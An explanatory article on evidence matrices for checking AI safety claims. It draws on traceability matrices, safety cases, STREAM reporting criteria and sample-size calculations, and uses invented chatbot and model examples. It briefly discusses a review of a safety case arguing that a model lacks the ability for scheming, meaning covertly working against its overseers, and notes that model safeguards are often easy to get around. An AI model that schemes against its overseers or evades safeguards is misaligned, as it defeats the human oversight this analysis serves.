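# Evidence matrices for AI safety claims

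## What an evidence matrix is and where the idea comes from

An evidence matrix is a table for checking how much evidence supports a company's claims about the safety of an AI system. Each row lists one claim, the evidence it needs, the evidence that exists, and the difference between the two. Engineers have long kept similar tables for spacecraft and aircraft software, but their use for AI is recent.

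Suppose that a chain of pharmacies puts a chatbot on its website. It answers questions about medicines in English and Spanish, and a human pharmacist can take over the conversation. A very small matrix for this invented product could look like this:

| Claim | Required evidence | Current evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot does not advise anyone to take more than the maximum dose on the label. | Pharmacists grade 2,000 realistic questions, half of them in Spanish, and find at most two unsafe answers. | Pharmacists graded 2,000 questions in English and found one unsafe answer. | 1,000 graded questions in Spanish. |
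| Users cannot trick the chatbot into explaining how to make an illegal drug from shop medicines. | Outside testers spend 40 hours on the released version and get no usable instructions. | Two employees spent a day on an earlier version and got none. | An outside test, and any test of the released version. |
| When a user reports an overdose, a pharmacist takes over within a minute, day or night. | Timed drills at all hours for a month, with every handover under a minute. | None. | All of it. |

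A list of test results for the same chatbot would have two lines, and both would look good. The overdose claim would not appear, because nobody tested it. Readers would also have trouble noticing the gap in Spanish, or that the attempts to trick the chatbot were made on a version the public never used, because the list would not include the claims the tests were meant to establish.

Suppose the developer adds that the chatbot scored 94% on a pharmacy licensing exam. This would be the most impressive item on the list, but it has no obvious place in the matrix. It may support the first claim, since a model that can state the right doses on an exam is perhaps less likely to get them wrong in use, but somebody would have to write that reasoning down and defend it.

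### Requirements and tests

The evidence matrix comes partly from the requirements traceability matrix used in systems engineering, the discipline of building large systems out of many parts. *Model Traceability* (2006) quotes Gotel and Finkelstein's definition of traceability as the ability to follow "the life of a requirement" from its origin to the finished product, and back.

*SWE-052*, a rule in NASA's software handbook, requires project managers to keep links in both directions between the software's requirements and how each one is verified. An engineer can follow the links from requirements to tests to find requirements that nobody has tested, or from tests to requirements to find tests that verify nothing anyone asked for. The links need not be one to one, but NASA treats an empty cell as a fault in the set of tests. The handbook calls design elements with no requirement behind them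 "orphans", and the chatbot's exam score is an orphan in much the same sense. NASA teams have to discuss whether each orphaned design element is necessary and, if it is, write the missing requirement.

The handbook's clerical advice applies to AI almost unchanged. The team should start the matrix at the beginning of the project, number every requirement and make one named person responsible for upkeep, because maintaining the links is laborious. When a requirement changes, the team can then look up which tests are affected. A related table, NASA's *Requirements Verification Matrix*, is closer to the "required evidence" column. It lists only the sentences that contain "shall", each with an identifier, its source document and how engineers will verify it. NASA wants the verification method chosen while the requirements are still being developed.

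A traceability matrix works well for a requirement such as "the software shall reject a thruster command that lacks a valid code", because an engineer can test that and fill in the cell. No single test settles a claim such as "the chatbot is safe enough for the public". People can accept the test results and still dispute whether they support the claim, and a traceability matrix gives little help with that question.

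### The safety case and its vocabulary

The other ancestor is the safety case, which exists for that step. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes the Ministry of Defence's standard, which defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In the NASA memorandum *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, Heavner and Holloway (2017) write that safety cases originated in the United Kingdom between the 1950s and the 1980s, after several incidents that included a nuclear reactor fire.

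Assurance in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport once mostly meant following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how accidents from the 1960s to 1980s discredited this approach, because a company could comply with the rules without ever assessing the safety of its system as a whole. In Europe, responsibility moved back to developers and operators, who now had to argue that their systems were acceptably safe (Kelly, 2003). Nuclear and rail regulators began to require an approved safety case before granting a licence, and the practice spread to aviation and later to self-driving cars. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument is convincing. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must explain why its information is enough, so a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices does not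 qualify. This is a warning for anyone drawing up an evidence matrix, which looks a good deal like a checklist.

The vocabulary of the matrix comes from this tradition. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that someone can assess as true or false. "Unit testing is complete" qualifies, but "We take safety seriously" hardly does. Evidence is a known fact or artifact that supports a conclusion, such as a test report, a log or the results of a trial. The warrant is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Heavner and Holloway describe it as the explanation of why the truth of the premises should lead a reader to accept the conclusion. For the pharmacy's dosage claim, the warrant would be that the 2,000 questions resemble what customers ask and that pharmacists recognise unsafe answers. Neither point is in the table above, and either could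 be wrong.

A defeater is a doubt that, if true, would make a claim false or its support insufficient. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter kind of safety case, covers two types, rebutting and undercutting. A transcript in which the chatbot tells a customer to double the dose is a rebutting defeater, because it counts directly against the claim. A discovery that the developer had trained the chatbot on the same 2,000 questions would be an undercutting defeater, because the test would then give little reason to believe the claim, though it might still be true. Authors using this method look for defeaters and record how they answered them, to guard against confirmation bias.

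Practitioners usually draw safety cases as diagrams, in one of two notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the safety consultancy Adelard, links claim, argument and evidence boxes. The argument box is optional, but NASA's *Claim-Argument-Evidence Notation Arguments* recommends including it. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club now maintains the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN, a rectangle holds a claim (a "goal"), a parallelogram describes a step of reasoning (a "strategy") and a circle refers to an item of evidence (a "solution"). A hollow diamond under a box marks a line of argument that the author has not developed.

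The standard's example is an industrial control system. The top rectangle contains the claim that the system is acceptably safe to operate. One branch below it contains the claim that the engineers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced all identified hazards, and the other contains the claim that they built the software to the right safety integrity level, a graded target for reliability. Under the hazard branch, a mathematical proof supports the claim that the first hazard has been eliminated. Fault trees, which work out how component failures combine into an accident, put the probability of the second hazard below one in a million per year and that of the third below one in a thousand. SCSC adds that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

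### What a table gains and what it loses

Heavner and Holloway rewrote the diagram for this control system as an eight-row table with columns for a label, a conclusion and an argument, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two formats. Every conclusion has its own row, so a reader can scan down the table and check whether each one has an argument. In a diagram with a hundred boxes, the same check means following every branch to its end. A table can also easily take extra columns, such as the status of each item or the person who has to close it. GSN's hollow diamond marks a branch as unfinished but has no place to record who will finish it or when.

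The row on the backup protection system shows this loss. Its conclusion is that engineers developed the system to integrity level 2, and its argument cell reads, in full, "By examining evidence for SIL2." The reader has to work out why that evidence is sufficient. Heavner and Holloway know that tables leave steps out and consider this partly an advantage, since readers who already know the field learn more when they fill the gaps themselves. That may be true of learning, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to trust a safety claim, because two readers can fill the same gap differently and never find out that they disagree. The third column of their table can solve this problem, since it has room for a warrant when the author supplies one. The four-column matrix for the chatbot has no room for a warrant, and a fuller matrix needs it.

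Tables also obscure how the claims in an argument depend on each other. The row stating that all identified hazards have been dealt with depends on three other rows and on an assumption, placed in the middle of the cell, that the engineers have identified every hazard. If they missed one, the system can still be dangerous even when every row is full. A table helps people check completeness only against its own list of rows.

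Diagrams do not guarantee a warrant either, because authors can leave the place for the reasoning empty. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the skills to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly working against the people in charge of it). The reviewers found evidence attached directly to claims with no argument in between. For example, the case claimed that the test tasks reflect the stealth a model would need for real scheming, and cited evaluation material without explaining why that material established the point. Besides diagrams and matrices, a safety case can also be written as text, and Holloway's *Safety Case Notations* sketched five ways of doing so. For most AI projects, it probably makes sense to keep the argument in prose or a diagram and use the matrix as its index and work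 list.

The evidence matrix is easily confused with the more familiar risk matrix, on which analysts plot how likely a harm is against how severe it would be. For the pharmacy, a failed handover after an overdose would rank high on severity, but its likelihood would be a guess, since nobody has run the drills. A risk matrix would show that guess as a coloured square like any other, while an evidence matrix would show that no evidence supports it. The two are useful together because the more severe a harm is, the stronger the evidence against it has to be.

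No standard appears to define "evidence matrix" for AI. The closest equivalents are the traceability and verification matrices of systems engineering, the statement of applicability used in certification, the assurance checklist, and the assurance case of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. CSA Group describes that standard as built around claims and the argument and evidence that support them.

### How the idea reached AI

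AI developers and government institutes took up safety cases in 2024 because tests of a model's abilities are enough only as long as it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues sketched an "inability argument" in October 2024, in which experts set red lines for dangerous capabilities and the developer shows that the system does not cross them. AISI expected inability arguments to stop working for much more capable models. The developer would then have to argue that its safeguards hold, or that the model will not use the abilities it has. These arguments draw on several kinds of evidence at once, including experiments and attempts by a well-motivated team of attackers that fail to break the safeguards.

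In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk, for illustration, as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No test of a chatbot measures that chance, so test scores alone are not enough. Someone has to argue from the test results to an estimate of the risk, and a safety case is a way of setting out the steps in that argument.

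Companies had already begun to write safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies on when a model's capabilities call for stronger precautions. By the time Buhl and colleagues wrote, 16 companies had promised to publish one and four had done so. A safety case covers a single system. It also has to justify the framework's thresholds, whereas a compliance check only confirms that the company observed them. Anthropic's sketch of its policy for more dangerous models already included "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind's framework listed a safety case, tested by a red team, as one of its levels of protection. AISI thought it was not yet possible to build full safety cases for models far more advanced than those of 2024, and was unsure how much formal structure suited AI. By January 2026, there was enough work on safety cases for *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for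 AI Systems* to sort their claims into types, such as those that assert safety outright and those that hold only under stated constraints.

Different readers need different parts of the matrix. A developer deciding whether to release a model mainly needs the last column, which in effect lists the work still to do. An auditor cares more about the two columns before it. She wants to open the report behind each entry under "current evidence", check that it concerns the version on sale, and see that the developer set the passing mark before it knew the score. A regulator who relies on safety cases lets each company choose its own methods and then judges whether the company has done enough. Buhl and colleagues consider this approach flexible but costly and less consistent than fixed rules. If every company used the same columns, the regulator could compare them more easily, but judging whether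 each had done enough would be no easier.

The UK Ministry of Defence set a precedent for buyers by requiring a safety case for all the equipment it acquires. A hospital considering the pharmacy's chatbot for a telephone service would first look at the setting of each test, since results from typed questions on a website may be a poor guide to how the chatbot handles frightened callers at night. It would also want to see the column of missing evidence, which the seller has the most reason to trim.

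## Writing the claims and choosing the columns

Reviewers have to find the claims before they can look for missing evidence. AI companies scatter these claims across system cards (the reports on testing and safeguards released with a new model), safety frameworks, customer contracts, blog posts and interviews, and some are easy to miss. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, treats any statement as a safety claim if it asserts or implies that a risk is acceptable. A promise to follow a procedure can therefore be a safety claim, and so can a table of benchmark scores if it implies that the company has a risk under control.

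### Collecting claims

The collector first decides which documents count and records the version and date of each. Samadi, for example, started from a research dossier that misdated OpenAI's safety framework by five months and relied on version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's when version 3.1 was current. DeepMind published four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, and the company may no longer make a claim that appears in an old one.

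She then copies each claim word for word, with a page number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does this when scoring companies' frameworks, and puts the quoted commitments next to its judgements. One quotation is a threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches when it gives "material uplift" to a "moderately skilled actor". That framework defines uplift through controlled trials that compare people with and without the model. A paraphrase such as "the model must not help hackers" would leave out the skill level and the comparison, which a tester needs to know.

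A contract may refer to claims set out in another document. If the supplier of the pharmacy chatbot warrants that it "performs as described in the documentation", the collector has to read the documentation, which the supplier can edit. Documents may also conflict. If the supplier promises a pharmacist at any hour on its sales page but only during shop hours in the contract, the collector enters both claims and asks the supplier which it is prepared to defend.

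These documents cover only what companies chose to write about, so she also needs a list of hazards compiled independently of them. For each hazard, she writes the claim that would have to be true for it to be under control, and marks the row as her own addition so that nobody later attributes it to the company. For example, a parent might ask the pharmacy chatbot about a toddler and get the adult dose. If no document mentions children, she adds a row on children's doses and leaves the current evidence column blank.

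Many hazards come from where a model is used. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety cases for the most advanced models have dealt almost entirely with large-scale dangers, and much less with what happens when a model is built into a product. In one of its examples, a system that recommends treatments for sepsis in intensive care might recommend a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose pressure is already high. This hazard produces a clinical claim, that patients do not get the drug when it would harm them, and a technical claim, that training penalised the model for recommending it in such cases. The two claims belong in separate rows because the clinical one could be false even if the technical one is true.

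A topic such as "bioweapons" is too broad to yield a claim about deliberate misuse. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for reports to specify the type of attacker, the route to harm and the capability that would help. The concern in its sample text is that a model could give expert advice on laboratory technique to a small group of attackers with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000.

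No list of hazards will be complete. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, developers cannot list all the hazards of an AI system in advance, because they discover many of its capabilities only after training it. A surprising test result or an incident is therefore a reason to revisit both the list and the row it concerns.

### Splitting a vague claim

Take the sentence "the model is safe against misuse". Two people can agree with it and mean different things, one that the model knows too little to help a criminal and the other that its filters catch criminals. To become testable, a claim needs a subject, a property, a threshold and a scope. For an invented model called Larch 2, the sentence might turn into these five rows:

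| Row | Subject | Property | Threshold | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Larch 2 with its safeguards removed | Cannot break into a company network unaided | No success in 200 attempts on ten simulated networks | Version 2.0 with standard hacking tools and $500 of computing per attempt |
| M2 | The filters and trained refusals of Larch 2 | Stop users from getting instructions for a nerve agent | Outside testers get no usable instructions in 300 hours | Version 2.0 on the website and the programming interface, in English and Mandarin |
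| M3 | The company's security | Keeps outsiders from copying the model | Hired intruders fail in a six-week attempt | All servers that hold the model, until the next yearly test |
| M4 | The abuse team | Reviews the accounts that the filters flag | 99% within 24 hours | All customers, every calendar month |
| M5 | The company | Will switch off any feature that lets users get round the filters | Within 48 hours of a confirmed report | As long as it sells Larch 2 |

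The numbers are placeholders, and working out defensible ones is a separate job. Splitting the claim has already brought up M3, which few people would think of when they hear "safe against misuse". M3 matters because a thief who copies the model can run it without the filters, and M2 then doesn't help. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives an argument with this structure for a model that could do serious harm. The argument relies on restrictions on the model and on the assumptions that nobody will modify it or steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

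Even if all five rows are true, Larch 2 may not be safe against misuse, because none of them covers fraud, harassment or requests written in Portuguese. The company can narrow the original sentence to what the rows cover, or keep it as a row of its own with a warrant that explains why the five are enough.

It is hard to give a general rule for how far to split claims, but a reasonable place to stop is when one kind of evidence could settle each row and one person could be responsible for it. A claim that contains "and" usually needs further splitting.

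### What a model cannot do and what a company will do

M1 is about inability, so the evidence has to come from people who tried hard to make the model succeed with its safeguards off. A half-hearted test produces the same low score as a real inability. M2 and M3 are about safeguards, and the natural evidence for them is a serious attack that failed. M4 describes a process, so it needs records over several months. M5 is a promise, and no test can establish what a company will do next year. A reader can still ask whether a named person has the authority to switch features off, whether the company has done so before, and what it would owe its customers if it broke the promise.

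Trained refusals are better placed in M2 than in M1, because a model that refuses a task still has the ability to do it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* groups trained refusal with missing knowledge as an intrinsic limit of the model, and counts refusal by an outside filter as a control. This grouping makes sense for an engineer who wants to know which component to inspect, but in a matrix it risks confusing refusal with inability. McCaslin and colleagues note that many safeguards are easy to get around, and that attackers may recover even knowledge that a developer has tried to make a model unlearn.

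Some claims are hard to split into smaller ones. *Position* (2026), which compares what AI governance demands with what outside checkers can observe, argues that behavioural tests suit claims that can be split this way, but are fragile when the claim is that a hidden property is absent. "Larch 2 has no concealed aims" would be a claim of the second kind. The paper's most favourable example, Singapore's AI Verify, works down from a principle to tests and a questionnaire, but even it leaves claims about deception and hidden objectives open. Such a claim can stay in the matrix, but its row should note that behavioural tests alone will not settle it.

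### What safety cases and company reports leave out

A good way to choose columns is to look at what people leave out when nobody prompts them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes a review of 112 studies, most of them on safety cases for AI and some on safety arguments in general. The researchers, from Australia's CSIRO and the University of Ottawa, found 1,235 papers by searching four digital libraries and another 807 by following citations from nine papers they already considered central. After discarding duplicates and irrelevant papers, they checked the references of the library papers they had kept, which added 46 more. They scored the remaining 123 studies from 1 to 5 on eleven questions about matters such as relevance, method and clarity, and dropped 11 for low quality. They closed the list in August 2025.

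Most of the safety cases made conditional claims and supported them with test results. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than another one without establishing that the other was safe, or without saying how much worse would be too much. Many also failed to state five things about their evidence:

- independence, or whether the people who produced it had a stake in the result
- coverage, or how much of the system's use it reaches
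- recency
- reproducibility
- linkage, or which claim it supports

At most one study in ten connected its claims to monitoring after release.

The researchers give a number only for monitoring. Elsewhere they write "many", which could mean half of the studies or nearly all of them, and they do not count the five omissions separately. Their sample consists mainly of journal articles, preprints and conference papers. Several of these outline a method, with no finished system whose evidence could be dated. Companies' internal safety cases may be better or worse.

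The researchers respond with templates, each of which joins a type of claim to a form of argument and to suitable kinds of evidence. Whoever fills one in has to declare the comparator or threshold, the quality of the evidence and the events that call for a new check. The templates combine into four patterns for situations that keep coming up:

- When new hazards keep appearing in tests, the developer restricts use, explains each failure and shows that the repair worked.
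- When there are no right answers to test against, the system has to do at least as well as whatever people accept now.
- When the system keeps changing, the developer compares each version with the last and keeps a way to roll back.
- When several thresholds apply, the developer decides in advance how to combine them.

In their worked example, a government office evaluates tenders, a task with no right answers. Two human reviewers used to score each bid, and in a pilot GPT-4o replaced one of them. The claim is that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. On 200 synthetic tenders, the human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the mixed pairs 2.8%. The researchers conclude that the office can safely adopt the system.

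This claim needed splitting. The figures measure consistency, and two reviewers can agree on an unfair score. The difference is also tiny, since 0.2% of 200 is less than half a tender if each tender counts once. The researchers add that 2.8% is below a limit of 5%, but the old process would have met that limit too. With separate rows for fairness and reliability, each with its own criterion, the office would have seen how little it knew about fairness.

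Company reports have similar gaps, and the STREAM standard can be used to count them. It has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, how testers drew out the model's full ability, the results, the baseline for comparison and the interpretation. A report earns half a point on a criterion for the minimum and a full point for more detail. McCaslin and colleagues revised the criteria after comments from 23 outside experts. A report gets credit only for what it contains, so a human baseline published in an earlier academic paper does not count. The score also measures only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for describing a bad test of a dangerous model if the description lets readers see that the test was bad.

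*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard, which all three writers had helped to develop, to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best-documented test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the companies gave an example question or full details of how it had drawn out the model's abilities, and none said which results would have changed its conclusion. But each did some things the others did not, and together they at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so they could have improved a good deal by copying each other. All three reports predate the standard, and current ones may do better.

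### The columns one by one

Each claim needs an identifier. Without one, a reworded claim looks like a new claim, and nobody can tell which tests belonged to the old one. The claim column should hold both the company's own words and the rewritten version, because the company may dispute the rewriting.

If the scope is missing, readers apply results from one version of a model to another. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state whether the tested model was identical to the released one and which safeguards were active. Readers cannot guess how these differences affect the results. In two chemical and biological tests of an OpenAI model, for example, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without.

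A criticality column helps people decide where to focus. Without it, they tend to fill the easy rows first, and a matrix can be 90% complete but have no evidence on a critical risk such as overdoses.

The required evidence and its acceptance criterion should be set before the results are known, or almost any result can pass. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but gave little idea of whether the model's level of capability was worrying. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. The model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of them. If the criterion had included the experts' score from the start, Google DeepMind would have had to make this comparison itself.

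The "current evidence" column should give the date, the model version and the exact form of the test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. The test asks models to find faults in laboratory protocols. When its designers later used their recommended version, in which a model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. An entry that read "virology test, no change" would have matched OpenAI's result but misled readers, because o3 did better than o1 on the recommended version.

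The next column names whoever produced the evidence, since readers will want to discount a company's assessment of its own work. It should also state who may inspect the evidence, because some of it is too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company show the details of such evidence to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The entry will often show too little outside access, since outside checkers lack the access that the safety requirements call for in every case that *Position* examines.

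The warrant explains how the evidence supports the claim, a connection left unstated in Google DeepMind's scheming case. The defeaters give reasons to doubt the claim, so that the row doesn't list only what favors it. The degree of support summarizes the row in a word or two, such as "partial". If nobody supplies one, a busy manager will probably count the full cells instead.

Missing evidence tends to stay missing unless it has an owner and a deadline. The expiry trigger is the event after which the current evidence no longer counts. A date alone is not enough for a system like the tender system, which runs on another company's model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* warns that suppliers may change such models without notice, so the trigger has to be the change itself, and somebody has to be able to detect it.

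The last column records what happens to the decision if the gap remains. The company might delay the release, leave out a feature or go ahead and accept the risk. Samadi argues that a threshold with no consequence attached only describes a model. Likewise, a matrix row with no consequence attached is only a description, and people will stop updating it.

Fourteen columns are a lot for a small project, and nine of them will do for a single decision by a team that talks every week. Such a team can put the most critical rows at the top and remember who owes what. It should add the other five once the matrix has to outlast the decision or outsiders have to rely on it. Here is row M2 in full, again with invented entries:

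| Column | In the minimum set | Entry for M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Yes | M2 |
| Claim | Yes | The filters and trained refusals stop users from getting instructions for a nerve agent. |
| Scope | Yes | Version 2.0, website and programming interface, English and Mandarin |
| Criticality | No | Highest, since many people could die |
| Required evidence and acceptance criterion | Yes | Outside testers get no usable instructions in 300 hours, half of them in Mandarin (set on 2 March). |
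| Current evidence | Yes | Testers got none in 150 hours in English on version 2.0 (20 April). |
| Who produced it and who may inspect it | Yes | A testing firm that the company paid. A government institute has the full report and the public has a summary. |
| Warrant | Yes | The testers had more skill and time than the attackers of concern, so those attackers would probably fail too. |
| Defeaters | No | The testers may have missed a method that attackers already share with each other. |
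| Degree of support | No | Partial |
| Missing evidence | Yes | 150 hours of testing in Mandarin |
| Owner and deadline | No | Head of safeguards, 15 May |
| Expiry trigger | No | Any change to the model or the filters, or a public report of a way round them |
| Consequence for the decision | Yes | No service in Mandarin until the testers have finished |

### Auditing claims from outside

An outsider with only the public documents cannot fill in most of these cells. In June 2026, Samadi published a proposed framework for this situation on a personal website. Samadi is its only author, and no second rater has tested whether others would reach the same scores.

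Samadi proposes that a claim is ready for audit when a reader can identify its subject, scope, threat model, threshold, evidence and consequence for a decision. He lists nine types of claim, including claims about thresholds, safeguards, governance and monitoring, and a single paragraph can contain several. The auditor then rates the document from 0 to 4 in eight categories. The category weights add up to 100 and range from 10, for scope and for transparency, to 18, for safeguards and the risk that remains after them. To calculate the score, the auditor divides each rating by 4, multiplies it by the category's weight and adds up the results. A company earns little or no credit for work it may have done but does not report. It can earn partial credit for redacted material if it says what it has withheld and why.

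The score measures only how well the document supports the claim. Confidence in the evidence gets a separate label of high, medium or low. Separating the two is the most useful part of the framework, because a company can write a clear and well-organised report about evidence that outsiders aren't allowed to see. With a single score, good writing would compensate for the lack of access to the evidence.

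The worked example is OpenAI's commitment to publish information about its safety testing when it makes a major deployment. Samadi gives it 3 out of 4 for scope, thresholds, governance and transparency, and 2 for everything else, for a total of 61 out of 100 with medium confidence. Medium seems too high, because the framework assigns low confidence when a claim depends mainly on evidence that is redacted, unspecified or still in the future, and a promise to publish results later seems to fit that description well. Some of the ratings also give the passage credit for material elsewhere in OpenAI's framework, so an auditor who judged the passage alone would give it a lower score. Changing the safeguards rating by one point moves the total by 4.5, so a difference of a few points between two documents means very little. Samadi warns against ranking companies by score, and says a company could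 game the framework by mentioning all eight categories without improving its evidence.

STREAM and Samadi's framework overlap less than one might expect:

| Field | STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Samadi |
|---|---|---|
| What the reader scores | One benchmark test in a company's report | One public claim |
| Scope | Version tested and safeguards active | Version, type of deployment, exclusions and update status |
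| Threshold | Scores that would point to the presence or absence of a capability, and whether the company set them beforehand | The threshold and the action that follows from crossing it |
| Details of the test | Most of the criteria, including grading, number of runs, uncertainty and human baseline | One category of eight |
| Safeguards | Only as a condition of the test | The category with the most weight, together with remaining risk |
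| Challenge | Results that would overturn the conclusion, and disagreements among the evaluators | Who judged the evidence and who can contest the judgement |
| After release | A forecast of how far performance may improve within months | Monitoring, reporting of incidents and triggers for revision |
| Confidence in the evidence | No separate label | High, medium or low |

Nearly all of STREAM's fields would fit into the required and current evidence cells of a matrix, where they are far more exact than anything in Samadi's framework. Samadi's fields are spread across the whole row. Neither has a field for who will supply missing evidence or when it is due. Samadi's framework is for judging documents that a company has published. STREAM is for describing tests that somebody has already run, and companies can also use it as a template for their reports. Its first version covers only benchmark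 tests, so it would help little with M2, where the evidence is an attack by human testers, and not at all with the promise in M5.

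## Deciding in advance what evidence each claim needs

A team that sets its pass mark after a test will usually find that the system has passed, even if nobody cheats. If the pharmacy chatbot gives three unsafe answers in 2,000, someone will point out that one was barely over the maximum dose and that no real customer would ask the question that led to another. Both points may be fair, but nobody checks the other 1,997 answers for any that were graded too leniently. Recording the pass mark before the test makes it visible when a team excuses failures after the fact.

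### Working back from the claim

The team can choose the evidence by asking what would happen if the claim were false. For example, the claim might be that a pharmacist takes over within a minute when a user reports an overdose. This could be false because no pharmacist is free at four in the morning, or because a parent types "my son ate the whole packet" and the chatbot does not treat this as an overdose. It could also be false because the software logs a handover when it sends the alert, but the pharmacist reads the alert five minutes later.

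A month of timed drills at all hours would reveal only the shortage of staff at night. To reveal the other two problems, the drills need messages that never mention an overdose, and the timing has to continue until the pharmacist's first reply. The team then decides which result would settle the question, which might be 720 successful handovers out of 720 if it runs one drill an hour for 30 days. The team also needs a rule for drills that settle nothing, such as one run while the website was down, and has to state any plan to exclude them before it knows how they turned out.

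This exercise also weeds out tests that could not have gone badly. If a model with a dangerous skill would get the same score as a model without it, the score is no evidence either way. (Statisticians compare the two cases with a likelihood ratio.)

A claim that a model cannot do something also needs a margin, because people find better ways to use a model after its release. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for further training and for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Once the improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

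### Raising the demand with the stakes

Engineers in other industries use scales that tie the strength of the evidence to the harm at stake. IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety functions, has four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, level 1 allows between one failure in ten demands and one in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Carmakers use ISO 26262, which has levels A to D, and choose the level by rating how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation comes up and how easily the driver could still avoid the harm.

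The ratings for cars also work well for the criticality column. A wrong dose can kill, customers ask about doses all day, and most of them cannot tell when an answer is wrong, so the dosage claim should get the highest level and a claim about the shop's opening hours the lowest. The team should assign the levels before anyone works out what the tests will cost, because an expensive test strongly tempts people to rate a hazard as less serious.

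A higher level requires different kinds of evidence as well as more of it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe how the mix changes in conventional software. At modest criticality, engineers can rely on statistical tests and experience in use, with some analysis to justify their assumptions. At high criticality, they rely mainly on analysis of the program and use tests to support it. Where analysis is very hard, as with many AI systems, assurance depends more on the architecture, such as separate components that check the system's behaviour while it runs.

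IEC 61508 also recommends stricter working practices at each higher level, and people using a matrix based on such scales can easily mistake following those practices for proof of the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, were astonished that the standard's users still disagreed about what building a system to a given level shows about its dependability. The criticality column should therefore set how much evidence a claim needs, and nobody should cite the level as evidence for the claim.

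### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the pharmacy wants to claim that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is unsafe. Call this limit p, so p = 0.001. If the true rate were exactly p, each answer would be safe with probability 1 − p, and n independent answers would all be safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a higher rate, a clean run would be even less likely. For 95% confidence, the run has to be so long that a system at the limit would get through it at most 5% of the time:

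(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the pharmacy needs 2,995 questions without an unsafe answer. Dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same number and is easier to remember.

If the criterion allows one failure, the team has to add the probability of exactly one, which is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and increase n until the total falls to 5%. The same method works for two failures:

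| Claimed failure rate | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

The pharmacy's original criterion was at most two unsafe answers in 2,000. By this calculation, two in 2,000 supports only the claim that the true rate is below about one in 320. If customers ask 50,000 questions a month, the chatbot could pass and still give more than 150 unsafe answers in that time, which is probably more than the pharmacy meant to accept.

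The criterion should also be fixed first because changing it partway through raises the error rate. Say the team plans 2,995 questions, gets one unsafe answer, and decides to carry on to 4,742, the number in the next column of the table, and pass the chatbot if there are no more unsafe answers. A chatbot exactly at the limit now has a 5% chance of passing at the first stage and another 2.6% at the second, so the real error rate is 7.6%. If the team instead starts again with fresh questions after every failure, such a chatbot has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

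The team also can't correct the unsafe answer and keep the earlier results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair may introduce a new fault. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without trouble.

A strict test can also fail a good system. If a chatbot gives one unsafe answer in 10,000, ten times better than claimed, it still has about a 26% chance of giving at least one unsafe answer in 2,995 questions. A team that expects this can plan a longer test that allows one or two failures.

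### When the calculation breaks down

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and randomly sampled from real use, that the failure rate stays the same, and that the graders recognise every failure.

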